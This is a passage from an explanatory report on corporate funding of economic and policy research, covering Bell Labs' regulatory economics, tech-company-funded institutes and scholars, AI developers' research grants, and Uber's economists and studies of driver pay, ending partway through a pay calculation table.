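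*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) uses citations to measure what other inventors did with the patents. It compares Bell patents with other companies' patents from the same year and technology class that had been cited equally often before 1949. The two groups were cited at similar rates until 1954. Over the next five years or so, other companies cited the Bell patents about 17 percent more than the matched ones. Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase.

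Watzinger and colleagues found no such increase in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. The Bell companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric, so a rival with free access to the patents had almost nobody to sell to. The main beneficiaries were in other industries, above all electronics. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, said the lawsuit had allowed the semiconductor industry "to really get started".

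The decree also confined AT&T to a regulated business, so its profits depended heavily on what regulators would allow. This gave the company good reason to employ people who understood regulation.

### Economists inside the monopoly

Bell Labs had few economists in the 1960s and decided to train its own. It asked every employee with an undergraduate degree in economics to consider spending a summer on the regulation of monopolies. Elizabeth Bailey, a computer programmer, volunteered. She tells the story in *Interview of Elizabeth Bailey* (Willig, 2010). The account is friendly, since Robert Willig had worked for her at Bell Labs.

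Bailey studied the distortions caused by regulating a company's return on capital. If a company's capital costs 6 percent a year and the regulator lets it earn 8 percent, the company gains 2 cents a year on every extra dollar it invests, whether or not customers need the investment. Bailey recalls that the managers were uneasy about a female programmer publicly theorising that companies like AT&T were inefficient. AT&T's three outside economic advisers, William Baumol, Alfred Kahn and Otto Eckstein, endorsed her work, and Bell Labs then paid for her doctorate at Princeton, where Baumol taught. She came back to head the economics research group, whose members included Willig, John Panzar and Gerald Faulhaber.

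The advisers gave the managers a scholarly reason to tolerate an unwelcome finding. The finding was also easier to tolerate than some others would have been because it attributed the waste to the regulators' method, and AT&T could cite it when asking for looser rules.

### The Bell Journal

In 1970 AT&T founded the *Bell Journal of Economics and Management Science*, which it paid for and gave away. *Publisher's Notes* in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine critical of monopolies, reports that Paul MacAvoy of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology became editor on the explicit condition that he could choose his own board and set the criteria for articles.

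In its second year the journal published "The Theory of Economic Regulation" by George Stigler of the University of Chicago, which became the classic statement of regulatory capture. Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the [regulated] industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. AT&T was then defending its regulated monopoly against new competitors, so the article hardly helped its case. But the company had chosen the journal's subject and given economists who wanted to write about regulated industries a well-funded place to publish, which is a mild form of agenda-setting.

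Early issues of the *Bell Journal of Economics*, as listed on EconPapers, included papers on railways, natural gas, cable television and the pricing of telephone calls. When AT&T broke up, the journal passed to RAND, the research corporation that began inside Douglas Aircraft, and became the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 1984.

The articles have remained influential. CitEc, a citation index for economics, counts 2,754 citations to Robert Merton's 1973 article on option pricing and 2,700 to Stigler's. The RAND Journal of Economics lists 19 winners of the Nobel prize in economics, up to 2010, who published in it or its predecessor. These figures are good evidence that the editors chose well, but they are little help in judging the smaller body of work that bore directly on AT&T's own cases. The ideas in that work have to be examined one by one.

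### Natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Reason's *Hanging Up on Your Phone Company* gives the standard illustration of a city with 100,000 telephone customers. Suppose a network costs $10 million a year plus $100 for each customer. One company serving everybody spends $20 million, or $200 per customer. Two companies with 50,000 customers each spend $15 million apiece, or $300 per customer. In symbols, if C is the cost of serving a given number of customers, then

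C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

for every way of dividing the market. Economists call this property subadditivity. It is much harder to establish for a company like AT&T, which sold local calls, long-distance calls and private lines over partly shared equipment, and Bailey's group worked on this case of several products.

In a 1977 Bell Journal article, Panzar and Willig then asked whether a natural monopoly could survive open competition. Suppose it costs $10 million to serve one town, $12 million to serve any two and $19 million to serve all three. A single company is cheapest, because splitting the towns among companies would cost at least $22 million. But the company has to collect $19 million, so the two towns that pay most must pay at least two-thirds of that, or about $12.7 million. A rival can offer to serve those two for slightly over $12 million. The third town would then have to be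 served alone for $10 million, and total costs would rise by $3 million.

Such a monopoly is called unsustainable, and the argument was useful to AT&T. The company had been telling the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that new long-distance companies such as MCI would take the profitable routes and leave other customers with higher bills. Panzar and Willig had shown that wasteful entry was logically possible, but their theorem could not show whether AT&T's costs actually had this unusual shape.

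The FCC sometimes accepted the argument for natural monopoly on thin evidence. According to Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier*, the FCC ruled in the 1970s that "competing cellular systems would not be feasible in the same area" and planned to authorise only AT&T. It abandoned the plan in 1981 and then licensed two operators in each market.

### Cross-subsidy

AT&T faced little competition for ordinary long-distance calls, but companies like MCI competed to sell private lines to large businesses. If AT&T sold private lines cheaply, ordinary callers might be covering the loss. In 1975 Faulhaber proposed a test for such subsidies in the *American Economic Review*. A service receives no subsidy if its revenue at least covers its incremental cost, which is the amount the company would save by dropping it. It pays no subsidy if its revenue is no more than its stand-alone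 cost, which is what it would cost to provide alone. Both conditions must also hold for every group of services.

Suppose ordinary calls alone would cost $80 million, private lines alone $40 million and both together $100 million. The incremental cost of private lines is then $20 million. If private lines bring in $25 million, ordinary callers pay the other $75 million, which is less than the $80 million they would pay without private lines, so there is no cross-subsidy. If private lines bring in only $15 million, ordinary callers pay $85 million, which is more than they would pay without private lines.

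Regulators traditionally used fully distributed cost, which divides shared costs among the services by some rule. In this example, splitting the $20 million shared cost equally gives private lines a cost of $30 million, so a price that raises $25 million passes Faulhaber's test but fails the regulators'. AT&T argued for incremental cost before the FCC, which rejected it for private lines in 1976 and chose a form of fully distributed cost.

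Faulhaber had the better economic argument, since any rule for splitting shared costs is arbitrary. But his test needs reliable cost figures, and AT&T held the figures, which the California dispute shows could mislead. If telephone customers had already paid for a product's development through the license contract, its incremental cost would leave out that expense, and the product could pass the test while receiving a subsidy. The California Public Utilities Commission wrote that the Bell System knew how to make meaningful cost studies and that, if it lacked them, "this is probably a conscious choice."

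The test also leaves out predation, because a price above incremental cost can still drive out a rival that is only starting to build its network.

### The antitrust suit

In November 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again, accusing it of using its control of the local networks to keep out rivals in long distance and equipment. AT&T's defense relied partly on Bell Labs' research record. The Online Archive of California's *Guide to the United States of America v. American Telephone & Telegraph* describes extensive testimony on the labs' research and on the integrated Bell System's contributions to American science and industry.

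The government's side found this hard to rebut. Roger Noll, a Stanford economist who met weekly with lawyers preparing a case in the 1970s, told Stanford News that they believed a deregulated industry would innovate more but "had no basis for proving it."

Another central issue was whether the Bell System was a natural monopoly. David Evans and James Heckman, consultants to the Justice Department, used its cost data from 1947 to 1977 to estimate whether two companies could have produced the same output more cheaply, and concluded that they could. Other economists analyzed the same data with different statistical methods and reached the opposite conclusion. Thirty-one yearly observations of a growing company that had never been divided were probably too few to settle the question.

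In January 1982, before a court had ruled, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, and the Bell System ended on 1 January 1984. Its economists' work did not save the monopoly, which was what mattered most to the company.

The breakup also ended the license contract. AT&T kept most of Bell Labs, and the number of researchers in the former Bell companies rose from about 1,200 in 1981 to 1,920 in 1997, before falling to 1,570 in 2001. The National Research Council nevertheless traces the decline of long-term, unrestricted research to the breakup, because AT&T now had competitors and could no longer count on its revenue.

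Regulators continued to use the economists' concepts. *Organization and Competition in Telecommunications* (Marvel, 1987) reviewed the field for the National Regulatory Research Institute, which served state regulators. Its first topics included sustainability and tests for subadditivity.

### Contestable markets and the airlines

Baumol, Panzar and Willig argued in their 1982 book on contestable markets that a single seller may have to charge competitive prices if other companies can enter the market easily and leave without losing money.

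Suppose one airline flies a route, each flight costs $10,000 and carries 100 passengers, and the fare is $130. A second airline can move a plane onto the route, charge $120 and make $2,000 a flight, then move the plane elsewhere when the first airline cuts its fare. Knowing this, the first airline should charge about $100 from the start. Now suppose the second airline must spend $50,000 on advertising that it can never recover, and the first airline would match its fare after ten flights. The second airline would make only $20,000 by then, less than it spent on advertising, so it stays away, and the fare can remain at $130. Economists call the $50,000 a sunk cost, and the theory depends on such costs being close to zero.

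Critics thought contestability theory suited a dominant company, since it implied that regulators need not worry about a large market share. But it gave AT&T less help than they feared. Much of a telephone network consists of buried cable, which nobody can move to another city, so by Baumol and colleagues' own reasoning local telephone service was not contestable. The theory also required free entry, which AT&T had spent the 1970s opposing. The book came out in the year of the settlement, too late to affect the suit. The theory did influence later regulation. Beker (2022) writes in *Baumol's Contribution to Telecommunications Regulation* that the designers of the new telephone rules referred to contestability.

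The clearest example of movement from Bell Labs into government is in airline regulation. In 1977 Bailey joined the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline fares and routes and was chaired by Kahn, formerly one of AT&T's three advisers. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978, and after Kahn left, Bailey was the only economist on the Board. She told Willig that the Act turned out to be the beginning of deregulation, because the Board still had many rules to rethink. AT&T had no obvious stake in air fares, so this is a case of trained people and ideas moving into government without regulatory capture.

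The Act was passed before contestability theory had its name, and the theory influenced airline policy only afterwards. In 1981 Bailey and Panzar argued that airline routes were close to contestable, because an airline can move its main asset, its planes, to another route. In 1986 the Department of Transportation approved two large airline mergers, Northwest with Republic and TWA with Ozark, over the Justice Department's objections and partly on the ground that other airlines could enter.

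If airline routes were perfectly contestable, fares would not depend on how many airlines served them. In a 1983 *Bell Journal* article, David Graham, Daniel Kaplan and David Sibley tested this with post-deregulation fares and found higher fares on more concentrated routes. Kaplan had worked with Bailey at the Board. In 1989 Severin Borenstein reported in the *RAND Journal of Economics* that an airline with a dominant share of an airport's traffic could charge more on routes from it. Airlines can change a fare within hours, while a newcomer needs gates, staff and publicity. By 1986 Baumol and Willig had conceded that trucks and barges probably fitted the theory better than airlines.

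William Shepherd, an economist at the University of Michigan, had attacked the logic of contestability in 1984. Baumol and colleagues assumed that a newcomer could replace the existing company completely before it changed its prices. Shepherd replied that a company might ignore an entrant too small to discipline it, but would respond at once to one large enough to replace it. He had an interest of his own, as a former adviser to the Justice Department's antitrust chief and a frequent witness in antitrust and regulatory cases. The airline evidence supports him on how real markets work. Contestability survives in a weaker form, as a reason for regulators to look at sunk costs and barriers to entry as well as market shares.

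In their defense, the Bell economists published in refereed journals, where opponents could answer them. Peer reviewers can check whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but AT&T's cases usually depended on whether the assumptions fit the telephone business.

### What AT&T expected to sell

AT&T sometimes forecast its own markets very poorly. In 1970 it launched Picturephone, a telephone with a small screen, in Pittsburgh, and expected about 100,000 sets to be in use by 1975. By 1974 only a few hundred were in use.

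A more famous forecast is poorly documented. According to a 2017 account in Reason, AT&T asked McKinsey in 1980 how large the cellular market might become, and the consultants forecast 900,000 telephones by 2000. The true American figure exceeded 109 million, about 120 times as many. Reason gives no source. A talk reproduced in The Digital Transformation People's *Telcos* dates the question to 1983, and So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* makes it about the whole world. The story may well be true in outline, but until somebody produces McKinsey's report, nobody can say what it forecast, for which market or with what qualifications. The forecast would in any case have been McKinsey's, not Bell Labs'.

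Contemporary evidence confirms that the industry underestimated demand. The first commercial service opened in Chicago in October 1983. Gregson reports in *Cellular licenses* that it was projected to have 7,000 to 10,000 customers in its first year, and that an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 had placed orders within a week. According to RCR Wireless, the country reached a million subscribers in less than four years. If McKinsey's figure of 900,000 was for the United States, the number of subscribers had passed it by about 1987. The FCC wrote in 1995 that no one had predicted how popular the service would be.

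The claim in *So What?* that the forecast alone lost AT&T the market is also doubtful. In the breakup, the cellular licences reserved for telephone companies went with the local businesses that AT&T gave up. AT&T returned to the market in 1994 by buying McCaw Cellular for about $11.5 billion.

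## Institutes and scholars paid by technology companies

Readers knew that AT&T's economists worked for the company. Technology companies have also paid for research at universities and think tanks. The funder's control over that research depends on who appoints the director, who chooses the projects, and how easily the funder can stop paying.

### IBM and Harvard

In 1964 IBM gave Harvard $5 million for a ten-year Program on Technology and Society. *IBM Gives Harvard $5 Million Grant For Study of Effects of Automation*, Hertzberg's article in the student newspaper, set out the terms. Ten faculty members, led by the dean of the Business School, would run the programme and appoint its executive director. A second committee of members from industry, labour and government would only advise.

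Harvard turned down IBM's first offer, for a study of how automation affects employment, because it found the subject too narrow, but accepted when the subject became automation and society. The director, Emmanuel Mesthene, gave this account in *Technology Makes Us 'Individuals'* (The Harvard Crimson, January 1969). He added that IBM had not interfered and had helped with research only when the group asked.

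The group's conclusions suited IBM anyway. Its report held that technology had given most Americans more personal choice and a stronger sense of their own worth, and Mesthene said the country would have to rely more on technical experts. A faculty committee that appointed an optimist could have got this report without any pressure from the company. The programme's broader subject probably also made a result awkward for IBM less likely. IBM had most to lose from evidence that computers destroyed jobs, and the effects on labour were now only one of many topics on the programme's list. Harvard University (1972) published a final review after the programme had run for eight years, two fewer than planned.

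### Facebook's institute in Munich and the Partnership on AI

In January 2019 Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years for an institute on the ethics of AI. In *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, Quiñonero Candela (2019), a Facebook director, named Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics at the university, as the institute's head. Quiñonero Candela also wrote that the company would "offer an industry perspective on academic research proposals".

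Lütge insisted in DWIH New York's *An Interview with Christoph Lütge* that the institute had no obligations to Facebook and that no Facebook employee would sit on its advisory board. Bavaria's science ministry assured the state parliament that the funder could not influence the research, but admitted that it did not have the text of the contract.

According to Knowledge (XXG)'s *TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, Facebook could stop paying after the first $1.5 million without giving a reason, and the agreement required Lütge to head the institute. If that is right, Facebook could have withheld four-fifths of the money. Even if it never interfered, the director would know that an unwelcome finding might lead it to stop paying.

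The Partnership on AI is a coalition that Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016 to study AI's influence on society and formulate good practice. They brought in members such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) quotes a complaint that no nonprofit "has any power in this partnership" and that the nonprofits' presence mainly gave it legitimacy. Access Now, a human rights organisation, later left, saying it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Leaving was probably the strongest protest a nonprofit could make, but it did not oblige the companies to do anything.

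### The dispute at New America

New America, a Washington think tank founded in 1999, had a closer relationship with its funder. It had received more than $21 million from Google, Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation, according to the Benton Institute's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*, a summary of the New York Times report that made the dispute public. Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, had also chaired New America until 2016. Its Open Markets programme studied monopolies, and the programme's head, Barry Lynn, persistently criticised the large technology companies.

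The first quarrel came in June 2016, when Open Markets invited Senator Elizabeth Warren to speak at a conference on corporate concentration. *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* (Cohen, 2018) reports that Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, emailed Lynn to say he was "imperiling funding for others" while she was trying to expand the relationship with Google. She also wanted talking points to explain to Google why it had not had more notice. In replies obtained by The Intercept (2017), Lynn wrote that he had told colleagues beforehand, that think tank staff did not normally warn outside companies about events, and that the co-sponsor had invited Google employees to join a panel.

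In late June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Open Markets posted a statement of about 150 words welcoming the fine. Naked Capitalism (2017) reported that the statement also urged American antitrust officials to build on the precedent by acting against Google and other dominant platforms, including Amazon. The statement disappeared from New America's website and returned a few hours later without explanation.

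On 29 June Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave and gave him two months to turn it into a separate organisation. *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader* (Hackett, 2017) repeats two phrases the New York Times quoted from her email. She accused Lynn of "imperiling the institution as a whole", but wrote that the decision was "in no way based on the content" of his work. The Times published its story on 30 August, and New America dismissed Lynn the same day. His team of about ten employees and fellows left too.

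Lynn's side blamed Google. He said Schmidt had complained to Slaughter about the statement. In Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017), Sarah Miller, a member of his team, said Slaughter had told Lynn that Schmidt was prepared to withdraw his funding from the whole think tank unless the team left.

Google denied that Schmidt had threatened to cut funding or had any part in the decision, and said its 2017 contribution had not changed. Jonathan Soros, New America's co-chair, told staff that neither Google nor Schmidt had tried to interfere, according to the Benton Institute's *New America Chair Says Google Didn’t Prompt Critic’s Ouster*. In a statement from New America (2017), Slaughter said Lynn had repeatedly refused to follow its standards of openness and collegiality, and that Google had known Open Markets' position for years. She had first tweeted that the Times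 story was false, and hours later that its facts were "largely right" but its interpretation wrong.

Nobody has produced a written threat, and Miller was repeating what Lynn had heard from Slaughter about Schmidt. The emails are better evidence of influence, whether or not there was a threat. A funder hardly needs to threaten an organisation whose chief executive already worries about upsetting donors. A year before the fine, Slaughter was treating a conference on monopoly as a danger to donations. In 2017 she faulted Lynn for not giving notice when his work affected other programmes, which it did mainly through donors. At a staff meeting after the story broke, she said that courtesy towards people who give money required "a heads-up" about bad news.

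Still, New America had housed Open Markets for more than ten years. It also paid Franklin Foer to write a book attacking the technology companies, though Foer says its chief fundraiser tried to distance New America from the book. A consultant hired by the board interviewed nearly 40 people. Most of the employees among them were confident of the think tank's intellectual independence and did not attribute Lynn's departure to a funder, though they may have been less candid with a consultant working for their employer.

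New America now discloses how much each donor gives and for what purpose. It chose not to adopt a policy on whether staff must warn donors about unwelcome work, which Lynn and Slaughter had disagreed about. Lynn's group became the Open Markets Institute, and one of its staff told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it accepts no money from large technology companies (openparliament.ca).

### Counting the money

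The best-known attempt to measure how common it is for technology companies to fund scholars is Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc*, published in July 2017, when the group was called the Google Transparency Project. Its analysts searched Google Scholar for papers on subjects such as antitrust, privacy and copyright that were written by recipients of Google's grants or thanked Google for support. They found 330 from 2005 to 2017. Google had funded an author directly in 54 percent of cases. In the others, an author worked for or was affiliated with an organisation that Google funded. Authors did not disclose the connection in 65 percent of the papers.

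The Google Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc* understates one of its findings. It gives 26 percent as the rate at which directly funded authors failed to disclose their funding. But 85 of the 179 directly funded papers it counts had no disclosure, which is 47 percent. The 26 percent figure comes from dividing those 85 papers by all 329 papers in the report.

The list also contained errors, several of which the group acknowledged within three days in the Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update*. The group removed two papers by Annemarie Bridy, whose only link to Google was an unpaid affiliation with a Google-funded Stanford centre. It also removed a paper published before its author's Google fellowship began, and conceded that two others had disclosed their funding. It kept papers by people who had held small Google fellowships years earlier.

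A harder case was Barbara van Schewick of Stanford, who had written at least seven studies in favour of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Google also favoured it at the time and had given her centre $2 million. Stanford replied that the law school's general budget paid for her salary, research and travel, and that none of the centre's resources supported her work. The analysts answered that Google's gift frees up other funds. They have a point about budgets, but it doesn't show that the gift affected her views.

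Google called the report "highly misleading" because it counted work supported by any organisation to which Google had ever donated, according to IBTimes UK's *Is Google paying academics to only research topics it agrees with?* In *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research*, Google added that many of its grantees had criticised it, and that the only known backer of the Google Transparency Project's parent organisation was Oracle, a Google rival. Abdalla and Abdalla noticed that the argument about Oracle helps Google's critics, because Google was discounting research on the ground that a company with a stake had paid for it.

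The list has no comparison group, which is a more serious weakness than its errors. The analysts wrote that the overwhelming majority of the papers supported Google's positions, but they did not rate a matching set of unfunded papers. They also cannot say whether Google caused the peak in antitrust papers in 2012, when American and European regulators were investigating the company. Scholars without Google's money presumably wrote more about antitrust that year too.

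Abdalla and Abdalla used the public web pages and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley to record whether each had ever received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies. They could not tell for many professors, so the last column below gives the lowest and highest possible shares, assuming that none or all of the unknown cases had funding.

| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, of known cases | Possible range |
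|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

Including graduate funding and past employment, such as internships, raised the share to 32 of the 33 ethics authors with known histories. The 58 percent figure is quoted more often, but it is the same for AI researchers in general. The companies were funding AI departments heavily, and the table does not show that they singled out ethicists. The four universities are also among the richest in the field, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

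The most careful count is Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They took 295 papers on social media from Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals, and checked whether each of the 1,210 authors had been funded by, collaborated with or worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the journal's own disclosure period, which ranged from three to five years. They found such ties in 49 percent of the papers, but only 20 percent disclosed one anywhere in the paper. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had such a tie.

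Only 21 percent of authors had any tie, so a fairly small group appears on a great many papers. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of company support. Among editors, 34 percent had ties, and the journals published none of them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that industry ties touched about 80 percent of the papers through an author, editor or reviewer. That figure is less certain because it assumes that the 82 reviewers who agreed to be named resemble the anonymous ones. The counts for authors are probably too low, since public records included only 14 percent of the years of company funding found on editors' CVs.

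### Conclusions and questions

Company money could change researchers' conclusions or the questions they ask. A direct test of the effect on conclusions would compare funded and unfunded studies of the same question, as Fabo and colleagues did for central banks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues left that comparison to future work, and neither the Google Transparency Project nor Abdalla and Abdalla attempted it. Elsewhere, research funded by drug companies reports greater drug effectiveness than other research does, and scientists funded by tobacco companies were less likely than others to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. Technology research may follow the same pattern, but the evidence on how funding affects its conclusions is still mostly anecdotal.

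The choice of statistical threshold could slant research without anyone falsifying a result. If researchers test twenty outcomes at the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, chance alone will produce about one positive result, so careful researchers apply a correction. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies involving Meta. In a study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results at a looser 10 percent threshold. In a study of the 2020 election, Meta staff and academics found that leaving the platform was followed by a 2.6 percent fall in votes for Donald Trump. The p-value, a measure of how easily chance could produce such a result, was 0.015. The correction raised it to 0.076, so the finding no longer counted as significant, though it would have passed the 10 percent threshold.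 The election team followed good practice, and the teams had different designs and aims, so the comparison doesn't prove bias, but it shows that whether a finding counts as significant can depend on a choice that the funder's own staff may help to make.

There is stronger evidence that industry ties affect which questions researchers study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the 295 papers into five subjects by the sources they cite. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. Researchers who study users tend to suggest remedies such as warning labels, while those who study platforms are more likely to suggest changing the product.

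A company can tilt a field this way without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 scholars each write one paper a year, half of them on users who share false news and half on how platforms rank posts. If a company gives grants to 25 of the scholars who study users, and each of them then writes two papers a year, the field produces 75 papers on users and 50 on ranking. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not establish whether the companies had picked sympathetic scholars or scholars had moved towards subjects that attract money, because their topic counts would look the same either way.

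Disclosure would help readers allow for either effect, but it also lowers their trust in the paper. Barrios and Lancieri (2025) estimated from a survey that people value a paper with a conflict of interest 39 percent less, on average, than an otherwise identical paper without one. This discount measures trust, not bias, so it may be too large or too small for any given paper. In ProMarket they report that only 2 percent of the economists they surveyed think their colleagues disclose conflicts adequately. Authors who disclose conflicts therefore lose trust that authors who hide them keep, and readers who suspect everyone will also discount papers by authors who have nothing to disclose.

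### Grants from AI developers

Frontier AI developers have begun to fund outside research on the economic effects of their products. They also control much of the data on how people use those products, which gives them additional influence over researchers. Uber had a similar advantage when it paid academics to study its business.

In 2025 Anthropic committed $10 million to its Economic Futures Program, which funds policy symposia and research on AI's economic effects. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) presents nine groups of policy ideas, mostly from the company's economic advisers, symposium participants and independent researchers. Anthropic wrote that the proposals "don't necessarily represent Anthropic's own policy positions". Lee Lockwood and Anton Korinek, economists at the University of Virginia, proposed studying taxes on the text that AI models generate and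 on computing hardware. Anthropic wrote that such taxes deserved serious study even though they would reduce its revenue.

The disclaimer fits some of the nine proposals less well than others. One is faster permits for data centres and power lines, and Anthropic wrote that it had "consistently advocated" such reform. Readers therefore have to judge for each proposal whether Anthropic is reporting it or lobbying for it. Publishing the list is agenda-setting in either case, because Anthropic chose which ideas to include and how to sort them. Korinek also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, so he is not a complete outsider.

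OpenAI announced support for outside research in April 2026, alongside a policy paper. According to Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*, the company offered fellowships, research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The credits help researchers but also encourage them to build their work on OpenAI's models.

Anthropic did not say in its October 2025 post who chooses the recipients of its $10 million, or whether it may review their work before publication. Harvey's report on OpenAI's grants does not answer these questions about OpenAI. When IBM and Harvard announced their programme in 1964, they named the dean who would head it and said that a faculty committee would be in charge.

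## Uber: company economists and the rules for drivers

Uber, the ride-hailing company, hired its own economists and paid academics to write papers with them. It classified its drivers as independent contractors, so minimum-wage laws did not cover them. City officials had to decide whether to cap the number of cars or regulate drivers' pay, often without knowing how many drivers there were or what they earned. Uber knew both because its app recorded every trip and fare and the time each driver spent logged on.

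### The team and its data

Jonathan Hall, a Harvard-trained economist who had held research jobs at Google and Pandora Media, joined Uber in 2014 and was its Head of Policy Research by January 2015. He and his colleagues later published studies of drivers' earnings, the pay gap between men and women, and the effect of fares on pay, usually with academic co-authors. Critics also relied on this work. Michael Reich, a Berkeley economist who favours minimum pay for drivers, drew on four national studies by Uber's economists and their co-authors when he studied California.

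Uber's records could answer questions that rougher data could not, such as whether drivers work less when pay is high. Some studies of taxi drivers had suggested that they do, because they go home once they reach a daily income target. Those studies calculated hourly pay by dividing income by an imprecise record of hours. If the record overstates a driver's hours, the calculated hourly pay is too low, so the error alone makes long shifts look badly paid. *An Analysis of the Labor Market for Uber's Driver-Partners* (Hall and Krueger, 2015) describes how Michael Sheldon repeated the test with the app's accurate hours. He found that drivers worked about 1.4 percent more when pay rose by 10 percent. When he added random errors to the hours, drivers appeared to work less when pay was high, as in the taxi studies.

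### Hall and Krueger's study

Hall's co-author, Alan Krueger, was a Princeton labour economist known for his research on the minimum wage. He had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers until 2013. He and Hall used anonymous totals from Uber's records for 2012 to 2014 and a survey that Uber had commissioned from a polling firm. Only 601 drivers, 11 percent of those approached, completed the survey, but their average hours and pay were similar to those of Uber's drivers as a whole.

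Most drivers had held another job just before they joined Uber, and only 8 percent had been unemployed. More than half drove 15 hours a week or less, and they earned nearly as much per hour as those who drove full time. Of the drivers surveyed, 79 percent preferred contracting to employment. These findings supported Uber's argument that its drivers valued flexibility and did not want to be employees.

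The best-known result was about pay. In October 2014 drivers in 20 large markets typically made $19.19 an hour after Uber's fee, while taxi drivers and chauffeurs on a payroll averaged $12.90. But Uber drivers pay for their own fuel, insurance and repairs, and employed drivers may not. Hall and Krueger left a detailed estimate of those costs to future research, noting only that Uber drivers earned more unless their costs, after tax, exceeded about $6 an hour.

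In November 2016 Hall and Krueger added an estimate of drivers' costs to a new version of their paper, which the National Bureau of Economic Research circulated as a working paper. In this version Uber drivers made $19.35 an hour before costs and taxi drivers $12.56, a gap of $6.79. Using data on the cost of running a car from the motoring organisation AAA, Hall and Krueger put Uber drivers' costs between $2.94 and $6.46 an hour, depending on the car and on whether the driver worked full time. Even with the highest costs, an Uber driver made 33 cents an hour more than a taxi driver. They also pointed out that some drivers run a rival's app at the same time, which makes Uber's hourly figures too low.

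They explained in the text and in a note that the $19.35 did not allow for expenses. But they titled the table containing it a comparison of "Estimated Net Hourly Profits", so a reader who looked only at the title would have thought expenses had been deducted.

Both versions disclosed Krueger's work for Uber. The first said that his contract gave him "full discretion over the content of the report". The second said that he had consulted for Uber in December 2014 and January 2015, and that Hall was an employee and shareholder. Neither gave his fee. The peer-reviewed *ILR Review* published Hall and Krueger's final version in 2018.

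### The Uber Files

The fee became public in July 2022, when the Guardian and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported on more than 124,000 leaked documents known as the Uber Files. According to Axios' *$100K got Uber research published in prestigious outlet* (2022), Uber had paid Krueger $100,000, and 981 scholarly articles had by then cited the study. The Guardian's reporter described such research as ammunition for Uber to use with politicians and the media. Krueger had died in 2019. One prominent economist told Axios that a payment of that size "is not trivial and is relevant".

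Uber also approached economists in Europe, where it was in conflict with French and German authorities. The Guardian reported that the files included a €100,000 consultancy arrangement with a French academic. ProMarket (2022) highlighted another inducement, Uber's promise of exclusive access to its data. This may matter more than a fee, because an economist can build a reputation on data that no rival can get, and so has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that controls it, even without being paid.

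The payments do not make the $19.35 figure wrong. Critics of the study have mostly objected to what Hall and Krueger compared it with, and some started from Uber's data to make their own estimates.

### What riders gained

In *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (2016), Peter Cohen, Robert Hahn, Hall, Steven Levitt and Robert Metcalfe estimated how much riders benefited from Uber's cheaper service, UberX. Cohen and Hall worked for Uber and the other three were academics. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. It is hard to measure because nobody normally sees how many customers would still buy at a higher price.

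When riders outnumbered available drivers, Uber's app multiplied the normal fare and rounded the multiplier to one decimal place. A rider whose calculated multiplier was 1.249 saw a fare 1.2 times the normal one, while a rider at 1.251 saw 1.3 times, although conditions were almost identical. The economists isolated the effect of price by comparing how often riders just below and just above these cutoffs accepted the fare. From almost 50 million observations, they estimated that riders gained about $1.60 for every dollar they spent, or $6.8 billion across the United States in 2015. At that rate, the average person paying $10 for a ride would have been willing to pay $26.

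The method is strong for small changes in price and weaker for the total, which also depends on what riders would do at much higher prices than usual. The estimate covers only riders, and a city considering a cap on cars would also need to know about traffic, taxi drivers and Uber's own drivers.

### From the fare to the driver's wage

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by trade unions, published Lawrence Mishel's *Uber and the labor market* in 2018. Mishel calculated drivers' pay from figures that Hall and several academics had published for 1.87 million drivers, covering January 2015 to March 2017. The average driver brought in $376.38 a week over 17.06 hours, not counting a booking fee of roughly $1.55 a trip that went straight to Uber.

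| Step | Calculation | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | 376.38 ÷ 17.06 | 22.06 |
| After Uber's 25% commission | 22.06 × 0.75 | 16.55 |
| After vehicle costs | 16.55 − 4.78 | 11.77 |
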